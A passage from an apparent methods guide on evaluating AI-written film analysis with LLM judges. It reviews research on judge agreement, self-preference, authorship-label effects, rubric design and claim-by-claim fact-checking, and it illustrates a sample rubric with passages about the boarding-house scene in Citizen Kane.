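For the human stories, where the scores did vary, the judge agreed most closely with people on elaboration (a rank correlation of 0.31), less on creativity (0.23) and hardly at all on surprise (0.01). The judge's creativity scores followed its elaboration scores most closely, while people's creativity ratings were more closely related to novelty, originality and surprise. Some of the disagreement may come from the human raters, since no judge can agree closely with people who disagree among themselves, but that can't explain the perfect scores.

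The researchers also tested seven automatic measures that need no judge, such as perplexity, variety of vocabulary and repetition of sentence patterns. Most of their correlations with the human ratings were between −0.2 and 0.2, so these measures are not a substitute for judges. Even the Creativity Index, which was designed to measure creativity, had a correlation of only 0.07 with human ratings of creativity.

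The most worrying example for film analysis comes from Polish law. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three language models sit the exam for membership of the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model had to draft a judgment on a case it had not seen. The official examiners marked the drafts. GPT-4o then marked them too, using the same criteria and a copy of the correct legal analysis.

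| Draft written by | Substance, examiners (of 90) | Substance, LLM judge | Language, examiners (of 10) | Language, LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

The LLM judge came within a point of the examiners on the language of the first two drafts, but it scored the language of the third, by the smaller Polish model Bielik, far too high. On substance, it scored every draft at least 50 points too high. The largest gap was on the use of legal provisions, worth 30 points, where it gave all three drafts 28 and the examiners gave them 0. All three would have failed the exam, which has a pass mark of 50 out of 100, but the judge's totals ran from 85 to 90.

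Three drafts and one judge from 2024 are too few to show how often this happens. But like passage C, the drafts had the vocabulary and confident tone of good work and got the substance wrong. Even to the examiners, they looked legally valid at first glance, and the faults emerged only on closer reading.

### Why the results differ

The mark scheme doesn't fully explain the difference, although the exam markers in the GCSE study had one and the judges of fiction did not. GPT-4o had detailed criteria and a correct answer in the Polish exam and still judged the drafts very badly. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger model, which may explain part of the difference, but no one has tested a judge of that generation on the Polish drafts.

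The range of the texts probably matters too. The GCSE answers came from pupils of all abilities. Among 16-year-olds, those who write fluent, well-organised sentences usually have more to say, so a judge that noticed little besides the prose would still put many essays in roughly the right order. In the English example that Fox and colleagues print, 16 of the 40 marks are for vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling and punctuation. Essays by leading language models are nearly all fluent, and the quality of their observations separates them.

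LitBench offers some support for this explanation. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked people to compare the stories their trained judge ranked highest and lowest for each prompt. People preferred the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time, although the same kind of judge had reached 78% on stories by Reddit users. The differences between the AI stories may have been smaller, or of a kind the judge had not learned to detect.

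An evaluator of film essays should therefore be cautious about results from school exams. A rubric can make the two tasks more alike, but the most important marks will be for claims about the film, and a judge has to know or check whether those are true. In that respect, judging film essays is more like marking the Polish exam. Film essays also leave more room for factual error than fiction does, because a story can't be wrong about events it invents.

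### Judges that prefer their own writing

An LLM judge may score its own writing, or that of a closely related or competing model. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output more than it deserves. Researchers have usually measured it by counting how often a judge picks its own answer when another answer is better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out a flaw in this method. A model mostly gives bad answers to questions that it finds hard, and those are the questions on which it will also struggle to recognise a good answer. It may pick its own answer out of confusion rather than favouritism. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the judge's bad answer with an equally bad one from another model, kept the rival answer the same and asked the judge again. They then calculated

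self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's equally bad answer).

They applied this test to four earlier experiments, using 9 datasets and 16 models. On average, confusion accounted for 89.6% of what the earlier method counted as self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On a set of open-ended questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B picked its own worse answer 39.1% of the time, but only 6.8 percentage points of that remained after the subtraction.

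The remaining self-preference may still matter. On the same questions, the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models showed none, but the 7-billion-parameter model showed 4.9 points, the 14-billion model 9.2 and the 32-billion model 11.9. One family is not enough to establish a trend, and all of these models are old. Still, the low average is not good evidence that a large current model has little self-preference.

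Language model judges can also favour text from their own model family. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found small effects in both directions. Gemma chose its own family's feedback 3.8 percentage points more often than other judges chose it, and Llama 2.6 points more often, but Qwen chose its own family's feedback 2.8 points less often. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them, regardless of who developed those models.

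These effects are modest, but the gaps between ranked models can be even smaller. In the subtitle benchmark by Nayeem and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna judged the writing of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family, which finished 0.02 points behind Gemini. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a developer with no model in the comparison. If every strong judge shares a family with one of the models being compared, the evaluator can use several judges and check whether each one ranks its own family higher than the other judges do.

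### Hiding who wrote the essay

Telling judges who wrote a text can change their verdict on it. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one story about an argument on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version in each style. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which of the two better matched the style. Some saw no author labels, some saw true ones, and some saw them swapped. The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's version.

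| | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| LLM judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Labeling GPT-4's text as human instead of AI increased how often judges preferred it, by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among LLM judges. The effect on the models persisted when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", so Queneau's fame was not the cause. The effect was 25.8 points when 14 models judged one another's versions against the originals. The poetry study had found the same tendency in people, who rated a poem lower on 13 qualities if they believed it was AI-generated, whether or not it was.

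Labels thus push LLM judges in the opposite direction from self-preference, but the two effects can't be relied on to cancel out. An evaluator can easily remove the label effect by hiding the names and deleting phrases that reveal the source, such as "Here is the rewritten version:", which Haverals and Martin cut from the AI texts. Self-preference would remain, because the judge favours something in the writing itself.

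The unlabelled results also suggest that LLM judges don't always prefer AI text. Haverals and Martin's judges split almost evenly between GPT-4 and Queneau, whereas the judge used by Tutone and colleagues preferred the AI stories on every quality. The difference may come from comparing pairs instead of giving scores, or from the quality of the human writing, since Queneau is a stronger writer than an anonymous contributor to an online forum.

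### Whose taste should count

The case for siding with general readers when they disagree with experts is that most writing is for general readers. A streaming service that wants short essays to accompany its films has little use for a ranking its subscribers disagree with. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI ones, so the general readers in their study were not unusual.

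Experts agree with one another more and give better reasons, but neither fact proves that they are right. People who trained in similar programmes may have learned the same preferences. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* cites the critic Mark McGurl, who describes how the slogan of American writing programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. A panel from either period would have agreed on many verdicts that a panel from the other would have rejected. Experts also don't always apply their own standards. In an interview after the experiment, one writer admitted that they had looked mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier text over the more unusual one.

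For film analysis, much of this dispute can be avoided. A reader may enjoy passage C more than B, but that doesn't make C an accurate account of the scene. Experts should have more say on accuracy because they can tell whether the description is right and whether it supports the conclusion. But a careful general reader who has just watched the scene may be a better judge of this than a professor who last saw the film ten years ago. Taste still matters for questions such as whether deep focus is realistic or expressionist, so a panel judging those questions should include people who would answer them differently.

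Averaging the scores from experts and general readers is usually a mistake. If experts choose a model's essays 27% of the time and general readers choose them 57% of the time, the average of 42% suggests a slightly weak model. A developer would learn much more from the two separate scores, which show that experts dislike the essays and general readers mildly prefer them.

### Matching the judges to the purpose

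Cost often determines the choice of judges. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $75 to compare ten pairs for quality, or $7.50 per verdict, and paid general readers about $15 an hour. If a comparison takes five minutes, which is a guess, a general reader costs about $1.25 per verdict. But general readers agree so little that an evaluator needs many of them. At those rates, 19 general readers cost about $24 per pair and three experts cost $22.50, so using general readers may not save any money. Either group will cost more if they have to watch the film being discussed first.

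Fox and colleagues put the cost of marking 1,000 exam papers with an LLM at between $1 and $120, or at most 12 cents per paper. No human panel can match that price, so an LLM judge may be the only practical choice for a developer who wants to score every new version of a model.

A sensible rule is to choose as judges the people whose verdict the score is supposed to predict, and to replace them with an LLM judge only after checking that it agrees with them on the same kind of text.

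| What the score is for | Who should judge | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether an audience will enjoy the essays | General readers from that audience | Use many readers, because individuals differ widely |
| Deciding whether the essays are good film analysis | Film scholars or critics | Have them watch the film first and give them time for a close reading |
| Scoring more essays than people can read | An LLM judge | Compare it with the relevant human panel on essays by the models in the ranking |

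The check in the last row should use essays that are all fluent but differ in substance, because telling a weak school essay from a strong one is much easier than choosing B over C.

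## Writing the assignment and the scoring instructions

The instruction "Analyse *Citizen Kane*" encourages writing like passage A. A writer can follow it without mentioning a single shot, and a judge has no clear grounds for saying that a paragraph about innocence and experience misses the point. An evaluator could instead ask how the positions of the four people in the boarding-house scene affect what the audience understands while the mother signs. Passage A doesn't answer that question because it never says where anyone is. A judge who enjoys smooth prose may still score it too high, but deciding whether a text answers a narrow question is easier than deciding whether it is good analysis.

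### Asking for evidence without supplying the answer

Assignments can also supply too much of the argument. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one for a review of *Identity* (2003), a thriller in which strangers stranded at a motel turn out to be personalities in one man's mind. The writer had to show how the film explores good and evil in human nature through its multiple-personality plot, its metaphors for childhood trauma and its confined setting, and then explain why it counts as a milestone. One of the two reviews printed in the paper repeats much of this list in its second sentence, and the other opens by calling the film a milestone. Both seem to have a thesis, but it came from the assignment, which already contained most of an argument. It is better to name the scene and leave the interpretation to the writer.

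A model writing about a famous film may also be working from memory. Nayeem and colleagues withheld the films' titles in their subtitle benchmark. To test how much a title would have given away, they gave five models only the title and release year of 50 films and asked for the same plot premises, synopses and key messages. GPT-5.6 Sol's plot premises scored 4.68 out of 5, compared with 4.58 when it worked from the subtitles. Across the three kinds of writing, no model's average fell by more than 0.23 points.

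For another 20 films, they swapped the names of two central characters in both the subtitles and the reference texts. Sol's average fell by 0.48 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 0.35. The drops suggest that the models had been relying partly on prior knowledge of the films, although the swapped names could simply have confused them.

Critics have written about *Citizen Kane* for decades, so a model's good paragraph on the boarding-house scene may only reproduce published criticism. Assigning an obscure film reduces that risk, but an LLM judge will then need more help to check the essay's claims.

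### What the judge has in front of it

A judge that receives only the essay has to rely on its memory of the film. Giving it the script or subtitles helps with some claims. In the boarding-house scene, the subtitles would include the mother's remark that she has had the boy's trunk packed for a week, so a judge could use them to challenge an essay that calls her reluctant. They wouldn't expose passage C, because subtitles don't record close-ups, cuts or focus. The judge needs the film or a description of the shots by someone who has just watched it to check those details. A narrow assignment also makes this description easier to produce. The signing shot lasts less than two minutes, so one person could describe it in an afternoon for use with every essay.

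A reference text (a model answer for comparison) works best when there is only one right answer. Even then, it has to suit the assignment. Nayeem and colleagues asked for synopses of 180 to 300 words but compared them with references that averaged 1,448 words. The judge marked 79.7% of the synopses as missing a major event, but this is weaker evidence of poor synopses when the references are about five times as long as the longest permitted answer. The writers also had only the dialogue to work from, while the references could include events that nobody mentions aloud.

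References work less well for interpretation. The judge marked 80.3% of the key messages as not matching the reference in meaning, but some may have been equally defensible readings. For an essay on staging, an accurate description of the shots is a better reference than a model essay, because it establishes what is on the screen without favouring one reading.

### Errors first, score second

The judge prompt in CineSubBench, Nayeem and colleagues' benchmark, is a useful starting point because it deals with generic writing directly. It casts the judge as a senior film critic and gives it the three reference texts and the three texts to be scored, but not the subtitles. The judge then works in stages:

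1. It identifies the central characters, conflicts, turning points and ending without writing them down. This is meant to stop it from rewarding a text that dwells on a subplot.
2. It lists the concrete errors in each text. Every error gets a type from a fixed list, a severity (minor, moderate or major) and a short explanation. The types for a plot premise include a missing central conflict, an invented event and "too vague". For a key message, they include "too generic".
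3. Only then does it assign scores from 1 to 5. A score of 5 requires a text to be exceptionally faithful and specific. The description of a 2 covers weak or generic responses as well as major factual errors.

Plot premises have an extra rule. A fluent but generic description can't receive a high score if it shifts the story's focus or leaves out the "film-specific trigger", presumably the event that sets this particular story in motion.

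Because omissions and vagueness count as errors, a text that makes few checkable claims is still open to criticism. Passage A would have several errors under such a scheme, even though nothing in it is false. The judge marked 20.9% of the plot premises as too vague and 58.2% of the key messages as too generic.

These figures don't show that the rule against generic writing works, because Nayeem and colleagues did not report scores from the same judge without the rule, and the error labels are the judge's own, with no human labels to compare them with. More importantly, the prompt has the judge score a plot, a synopsis and a message against references, not free interpretation. Anyone who adapts it for film essays has to replace the references and most of the error types.

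### Reasons that another person can check

In pairwise comparison, the judge needs no scale but must choose one text unless ties are allowed. Choosing passage A over passage C would not mean that either is good analysis, so it is worth collecting the judge's reasons as well. The two *Identity* reviews contain examples of useful reasons.

Wang and colleagues had three annotators compare the reviews. In the guidelines, they told the annotators to support their points with a short quotation or a reference to a specific part of the text, and not just to call a review "better" or "illogical". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then merged the annotators' comments and removed the vague ones.

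It removed the comment "The writing flows naturally" because the annotator gave no example. It kept the criticism that the weaker review treats the killings as a symptom of post-traumatic stress, when they represent the man's psychiatric treatment. Anyone who has seen the film can check this. It also kept the complaint that the same review discusses image and sound without describing a specific shot, which readers can check from the review alone. The removed comment fails a version of the substitution test because it could be attached to almost any competent review.

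The filter was not very strict, since the final list still includes praise for the winning review's professional terminology and "sharp writing style", which passage C could earn as easily. Under the guidelines, annotators had to judge writing quality and completeness, not factual accuracy. They criticised a factual mistake anyway, but instructions for judging film analysis should explicitly include factual accuracy.

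A model can also reach the correct verdict for poor reasons. In another of the paper's examples, two OpenAI models compared sets of advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Both chose the set that human experts preferred. o3 identified that the losing set broke the limit and never named the game, and it gave three of the experts' four reasons. The smaller o3-mini gave none of them, and instead credited the winning set for announcing that it was under 100 characters and for using emoji.

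Wang and colleagues measure rationale consistency, the share of the experts' reasons that a model reproduces. Each reason from the model can match only one from the experts, so a single broad remark can't count several times. The best of the 19 models they tested reached only about 0.4. That may be too harsh, because a model can have a good reason that the experts didn't list, and a model limited to five reasons can't cover a list of six or seven. The measure can still show differences between models that their verdicts don't. The two OpenAI models chose the experts' preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

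Training a judge only to choose the right winner can make its reasons worse. When Wang and colleagues did this, the share of reasons that praised one text without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%. When they also rewarded the judge for matching the experts' reasons, the share fell to 0.05%. Most evaluators can't retrain their judge, but they can require a quotation with every reason and reject any that lack one.

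### One judge or several

Netflix uses a separate judge for each criterion when it scores show synopses. It found that a single prompt covering several criteria was less accurate. The system, developed by Netflix staff Gabriela Alessio, Cameron Taylor and Cameron R. Wolfe, scores hundreds of thousands of synopses, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). A summary of their post on daily.dev lists the criteria as tone, clarity, precision and factuality. The system samples each score five times and combines the results, and it uses several AI agents to check facts. The judges agreed with Netflix's creative writers at least 85% of the time.

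That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the writers' scores were distributed. If the writers approved 80% of synopses on some criterion, a judge that approved everything would agree with them 80% of the time. Netflix also found that viewers were more likely to start shows with high-scoring synopses and less likely to abandon them. This is encouraging, although the company may take more care over the synopses of shows it expects to be popular. A synopsis also has a different purpose from an essay, since it has to attract a viewer without giving the story away.

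Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, came close to the opposite conclusion in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (2026). They tested several ways of instructing an LLM judge on material that included 235 argumentative essays by US pupils in grades 6 to 12, which experts had scored from 1 to 6. The simplest method put the whole rubric in one prompt. The others broke the rubric into weighted subcriteria, had a language model rewrite it, or used software to optimise the prompt. The table shows the average distance from the experts' scores as a share of the scale, so lower is better.

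| Judge | Single rubric | Weighted subcriteria | Rewritten rubric | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.155 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.167 | 0.152 | 0.300 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

With every judge, the single rubric did about as well as the other methods or better. Many of the gaps are tiny, and with GPT-4.1 the rewritten rubric was slightly ahead. The optimised prompts did badly with four of the five judges. Dev and colleagues suspect that the software had fitted these prompts too closely to the artificial examples used for training.

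Their headline result is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the comparison is with weaker judge models that also used a single rubric. It therefore shows the benefit of a better model, not simpler instructions. The table is the relevant evidence for choosing a method.

Splitting up the work did help some models in one case. Dev and colleagues had each model check one point at a time on 48 biology answers, some with as many as 22 required points. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, and the two mini models also improved, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did slightly worse.

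The Netflix and RAND results conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies divided the scoring differently. Netflix used four broad qualities. In RAND's essay test, a language model wrote the subcriteria, and software set their weights using artificial examples. RAND also left out reasoning models, so its results may not apply to the strongest current judges. It seems sensible to start with one short rubric and split it only if splitting brings the scores closer to human judges' scores on the same essays.

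### When the judge ignores the rubric

A judge can score every criterion as instructed and still base its overall verdict on something else. Suppose it scores passage B higher than passage A on evidence and explanation, scores A higher only on fluency, and then picks A overall. In a single case, it may just have weighted fluency heavily. But if no set of weights can account for its verdicts over hundreds of cases, something outside the rubric is probably influencing them.

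Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call the extent to which the criterion scores explain the overall verdict schematic adherence. They measured it on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from Chatbot Arena, where a judge compares each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The judge scored five criteria and then gave an overall verdict. For each judge, the researchers looked for the weights that best fit

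verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + b₃ × safety + b₄ × conciseness + b₅ × style + error.

Schematic adherence is the R² of this formula, the share of the variation in the verdicts that it reproduces. A value of 1 would mean that the criterion scores fully account for the verdicts. Feuer and colleagues also tried a version of the formula with squares and products of the criterion scores, and kept whichever version fitted better.

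None of the judges came close to 1. The unexplained share was 26.2% for GPT-4o mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For QwQ-32B, it was 51.9% with reasoning switched on and about 60% without. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, a smaller relative of the model Moëll tested, it was 70.8% with reasoning and between 87% and 91% without.

Scores on most pairs of criteria also had correlations above 0.93, so five scores gave little more information than one. This could be a halo effect, but some of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality. The models ranged from GPT-4 to a very small model from 2022, which would have been worse at almost everything.

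The figures probably overstate how often judges ignore a rubric. The researchers told the judge to decide how much each criterion should count for each question, and a formula with fixed weights counts the resulting differences as unexplained variation. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-32B also failed to give a usable score in roughly 13% to 17% of judgments, and the researchers recorded these as "no preference". Neither point removes the concern, since QwQ-32B's unexplained share stayed at about 60% even in a test where fewer than 1% of its scores were unusable. All four judges are now old, so evaluators should calculate the figure for the judge they are using.

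An evaluator can avoid this problem by not asking the judge for an overall verdict. The judge marks each criterion, and the evaluator adds up the marks using weights chosen in advance, so the total must follow the rubric. Good prose can still raise the mark for evidence, so the criteria need careful wording.

### A sample rubric

The following assignment and rubric put these points together. They are a starting point that nobody has tested against human judges.

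> In the boarding-house scene of *Citizen Kane*, the mother signs the papers that make Thatcher her son's guardian. In 70 to 80 words, explain how the staging and camerawork affect what the audience understands during the signing. Describe at least two details and say what they do.

The judge receives the essay and a shot description written by someone who has just watched the scene. It first lists every detail of staging, camerawork, editing or sound in the essay and labels each one as true, false or impossible to tell from the description. It then quotes each explanation and notes which details support it. After these steps, it assigns marks for evidence and explanation. The judge marks fluency in a separate call, so that the prose has less chance to influence the other marks.

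| Mark | Evidence | Explanation | Fluency (reported separately) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No true detail, or the argument depends on false ones | None, or one that would fit many other films or depends on false details | Hard to follow |
| 1 | One true detail | Claims that a true detail has an effect but not how | Understandable but choppy or badly ordered |
| 2 | Two or more true details and a minor error | Explains how a true detail affects the audience | Clear |
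| 3 | Two or more true details and no errors | Explains how several true details work together | Clear and enjoyable to read |

The analysis score is the sum of evidence and explanation, out of 6. Details beyond the second earn no points, so writers have no reason to pad an essay with them. The judge should not deduct points for a reading it disagrees with if the details support that reading. The evaluator also reports the number of false details, because two essays with the same score can differ in how badly they mislead a reader.

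| Passage | Evidence | Explanation | Analysis score | False details | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | at least 3 | 3 |

Passage A mentions "every element of the composition" but doesn't describe any of them. B gets full marks for evidence but loses a mark for explanation because it explains the effect of the boy's visibility but not what the adults' positions add. C gets no marks for its close-ups, cuts or blurred window, or for the explanation that relies on them. A and C have the same analysis score, but the count of false details shows that C is the one likely to mislead a reader.

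Adding the fluency mark to the total would leave B ahead with 6 out of 9, but A and C would each have 3 points for their prose alone. A developer who trained a model on that total would reward the model for writing like A.

The result for C depends on the shot description. Without it, a judge that doesn't remember the scene could reasonably accept C's details and give C a 3 for evidence. It could also give C a 3 for explanation, because C links the close-ups, the cuts and the blur in one argument. C would then beat B by 6 to 5 under the same rubric.

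## Finding and checking the specific claims in an essay

An overall score doesn't show which statements in an essay are true. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on questions written by linguists and literary scholars, and an LLM judge scored three qualities of the answers separately. On the 40 literary analysis questions, the answers averaged 83.7% for relevance but only 36.9% for accuracy and 27.6% for covering the points in the expert's own answer. Some weak models lowered the averages, but a judge that scored only relevance would still have missed most of the errors and omissions.

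An evaluator can separate these qualities in a film essay by checking it one claim at a time:

1. Set aside the essay's reading (the interpretation it argues for) and split the rest into single claims.
2. Apply the substitution test to each claim to find the ones that are specific to this film.
3. Check those claims against the film or, where they are enough, the script or subtitles.
4. Decide whether each true claim supports the reading.

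The evaluator reports the results beside the overall score and doesn't add them to it.

### The three passages, claim by claim

Passage B makes eight claims before it gives an interpretation. The shot starts on the boy in the snow. The camera moves back through the window into the house. The mother and Thatcher sit down at a table close to the lens. The father objects, and at first he stands farther back. The boy stays in the window, in focus, and there is no cut. The passage's interpretation is that the audience watches the boy play, unaware, while his mother signs.

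Passage C concludes that the boy disappears from the image before the contract sends him away. It also makes eight claims about the scene. According to the passage, Welles builds the scene from increasingly tight close-ups, which show the mother's hand, Thatcher's glance and the father's eyes. The passage also claims that the window is a white blur, that the boy can't be distinguished from the snow, and that each cut draws the adults closer together.

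Passage A is harder to divide because it consists almost entirely of conclusions. If we treat the line about innocence and experience as its reading of the scene, eight claims remain, including that the scene is pivotal and that it lingers in the mind.

For comparison, here is a list of details with no argument:

> The scene takes place in Colorado in 1871. The boy has a sled. The signing shot lasts about a minute and three quarters. A hat trembles on the table.

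| Text | Claims | Film-specific | True, of the film-specific | Support the reading, of the true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0% | – | – |
| B | 8 | 100% | 100% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| C | 8 | 100% | 0% | – |
| List of details | 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If a judge counted only specific details, C would tie with B, and a judge with concreteness bias might then choose C for its vivid wording. A count of false claims wouldn't separate A from B, since neither has any. The list matches B in every column except the last, because it doesn't include any explanation of what the details do and so has no reading for them to support.

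B loses marks in that column because its argument about the boy doesn't use the father's objection, his position or the table's place near the lens. This step needs more judgment than the others, and someone else might count the table, because it makes the signing prominent, and get six out of eight.

### Splitting the text

The method of splitting and checking comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 to measure factual accuracy. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes an open-source version, a language model breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A model then checks each fact against a source, and the score is

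FActScore = supported facts ÷ all facts.

The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Film essays fit none of these assumptions well. People can dispute whether a shot isolates a character. The trembling hat matters less than the absence of a cut, and the two published descriptions of the lighting in the boarding-house scene contradict each other.

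Later methods fix some of these problems. *DecMetrics* (2025) reviews several, including VeriScore, which first checks whether a claim can be verified, and a method that rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. For example, the second method would change "There is no cut" to "There is no cut in the shot in which the mother signs." The paper also cites a finding by Wanner and colleagues that the results of fact-checking depend on how the software splits the text.

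An evaluator should fix the rules for splitting essays into claims in advance and use them for every essay, because a finer split can change the score. In Passage C, for example, splitting the first two sentences more finely would add the claims that the mother holds a pen, that there is a window behind the adults and that there is snow outside. All three are true, so C's score would rise from 0 of 8 to 3 of 11, or 27%, even though the passage would be no more accurate about how Welles shot the scene.

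The labels a checker can assign also matter. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an LLM checker labels each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual. "Unverifiable" serves the same purpose as "impossible to tell" in the sample rubric.

### Deciding what is specific

The substitution test needs a carefully chosen replacement, because a single swap can mislead. "There is no cut", for example, would be true of any long take. A safer method is to try several films with a comparable scene, such as parents deciding a child's future, and count a claim as specific if it becomes wrong for most of them.

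*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a similar test for feedback on scientific papers. Researchers paired a model's comments on one paper with human comments on another. If the model's comments were generic, they would overlap with the human comments on the wrong paper almost as much as with those on the right one. For papers from the *Nature* journals, the researchers drew the wrong paper from the same journal and broad field, so that a change of subject would not exaggerate the difference in overlap.

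Another method compares a model's texts with one another. *Identifying Aspects in Peer Reviews* (2025) lists the aspects each review covers and calculates Jaccard similarity, the number of aspects two reviews share divided by the number that appear in either. Across different papers, GPT-4o's reviews were more alike in the aspects they covered than human reviews were. This suggests generic writing but doesn't prove it, because a good reviewer also checks the same few things every time, and reviews that cover the same aspects can still make different claims about each paper.

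Software can also score specificity directly. *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (2026) defines specificity as the amount and precision of detail conveyed. The early tool SpeciTeller was trained mainly on news. *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (2018) reports that such tools did worse on other kinds of text, and presents one that adapts to a new kind of text without labelled examples of it.

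People tend to rate longer sentences as more specific. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) reports that in sentences from film reviews, word count alone had a rank correlation of 0.58 with human ratings of specificity. The paper's own measure scores how broad the named things are, and narrower terms score lower. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29.32, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 81.60. But changing San Diego to Boston would make the sentence false and presumably leave the score about the same. These measures could help sort thousands of essays, but they would not catch passage C.

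Details added on request can also be false. In *MovieCORE*, Faure, Chen and colleagues (2025) used several language models to write questions and answers about film clips. A first answer about two costumed characters mentioned a "deepening bond" and themes of teamwork and trust. After other models demanded concrete evidence, the revised answer described one character saving the other from a fall and the pair crossing a rooftop. The revised answer is clearly more specific, but the models that wrote it had only text about the clip, and people checked 150 of the 4,930 question-and-answer pairs. A writer who can't see the film could easily respond to a demand for evidence with false details, as in passage C.

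### Checking claims against the film

In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?*, Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues (2025) measured how much different sources help a model check claims. They wrote 868 pairs of claims about 53 films. Each pair had a true claim and a false version that changed as few words as possible. The model judged each claim separately and got credit only for getting both right, so guessing would score 25%.

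| What the checker had | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: film's title and year | 45.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: Wikipedia synopsis | 27.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: frames from the whole film | 37.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: subtitles | 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro: frames and subtitles | 63.8% |
| People, from memory after watching | 84.1% |

Oddly, the model did worse with a synopsis than with only the title, perhaps because it rejected true claims that the synopsis left out. Zaranis and colleagues noticed that several models rejected claims too readily, which is another reason to allow the label "unverifiable".

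For some claims, the researchers had marked the part of the film that showed whether the claim was true. When Gemini received subtitles and frames from that part, its score on those claims rose from 59.4% to 74.0%. An evaluator should therefore give the checking model the scene under discussion rather than the whole film. Newer models may score much higher. The claims were about the story, so subtitles would help less with an essay about camerawork.

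The 45.4% from the title alone suggests that the model remembered some of the films, even though the researchers had favoured older films with few online reviews. Memory is a bigger problem with famous films. *An evaluation of LLMs for generating movie reviews* (Sands, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared IMDb users' reviews of six well-known films with reviews that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 wrote from the subtitles or screenplays. GPT-4o praised the "hauntingly beautiful score" of *Titanic* without having heard the soundtrack, presumably repeating what it had learned elsewhere. The phrase also fails the substitution test. GPT-4o's reviews of *Avatar* are more specific because they name the composer, James Horner, but he also scored *Titanic*, so even that claim fits two of the six films.

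Names are a poor measure of specificity, because a reviewer could supply them from a cast list alone. Sands and colleagues write in their discussion that the models' reviews often lack character names, but their counts of common phrases show that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 frequently name characters, actors and directors.

In a survey, 50 people guessed whether each of five reviews was written by a person or a model. They were right 51% of the time on average, no better than chance, though five reviews are too few to generalise from. The researchers otherwise compared wording, sentiment and emotion, but did not check whether the reviews described the films correctly, so a review like passage C could have done well on every measure.

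In *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts*, Arita, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) took more precautions when comparing human and model critiques of artworks. They removed very famous works, checked every claim for obvious factual errors and excluded facts that a viewer couldn't infer from the image. A memorised claim can still be true and useful to a reader. It is a problem only if the score is meant to show that the model can analyse a film nobody has written about.

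### Deciding whether the evidence supports the reading

A detail that really appears in a text can still be the wrong evidence for a claim about it. Thai and Iyyer (2025), in *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models*, removed a quotation from a piece of literary criticism, gave a model the whole novel and asked it to find the missing passage. One critic had argued that Chillingworth, the villain of *The Scarlet Letter*, belongs to melodrama. Three leading models chose a description of his uneven shoulders. That passage is in the novel and about the right character, but the critic had quoted one in which "a writhing horror" twists across his face. A human expert also considered the passage about his shoulders but rejected it because the other was much more melodramatic.

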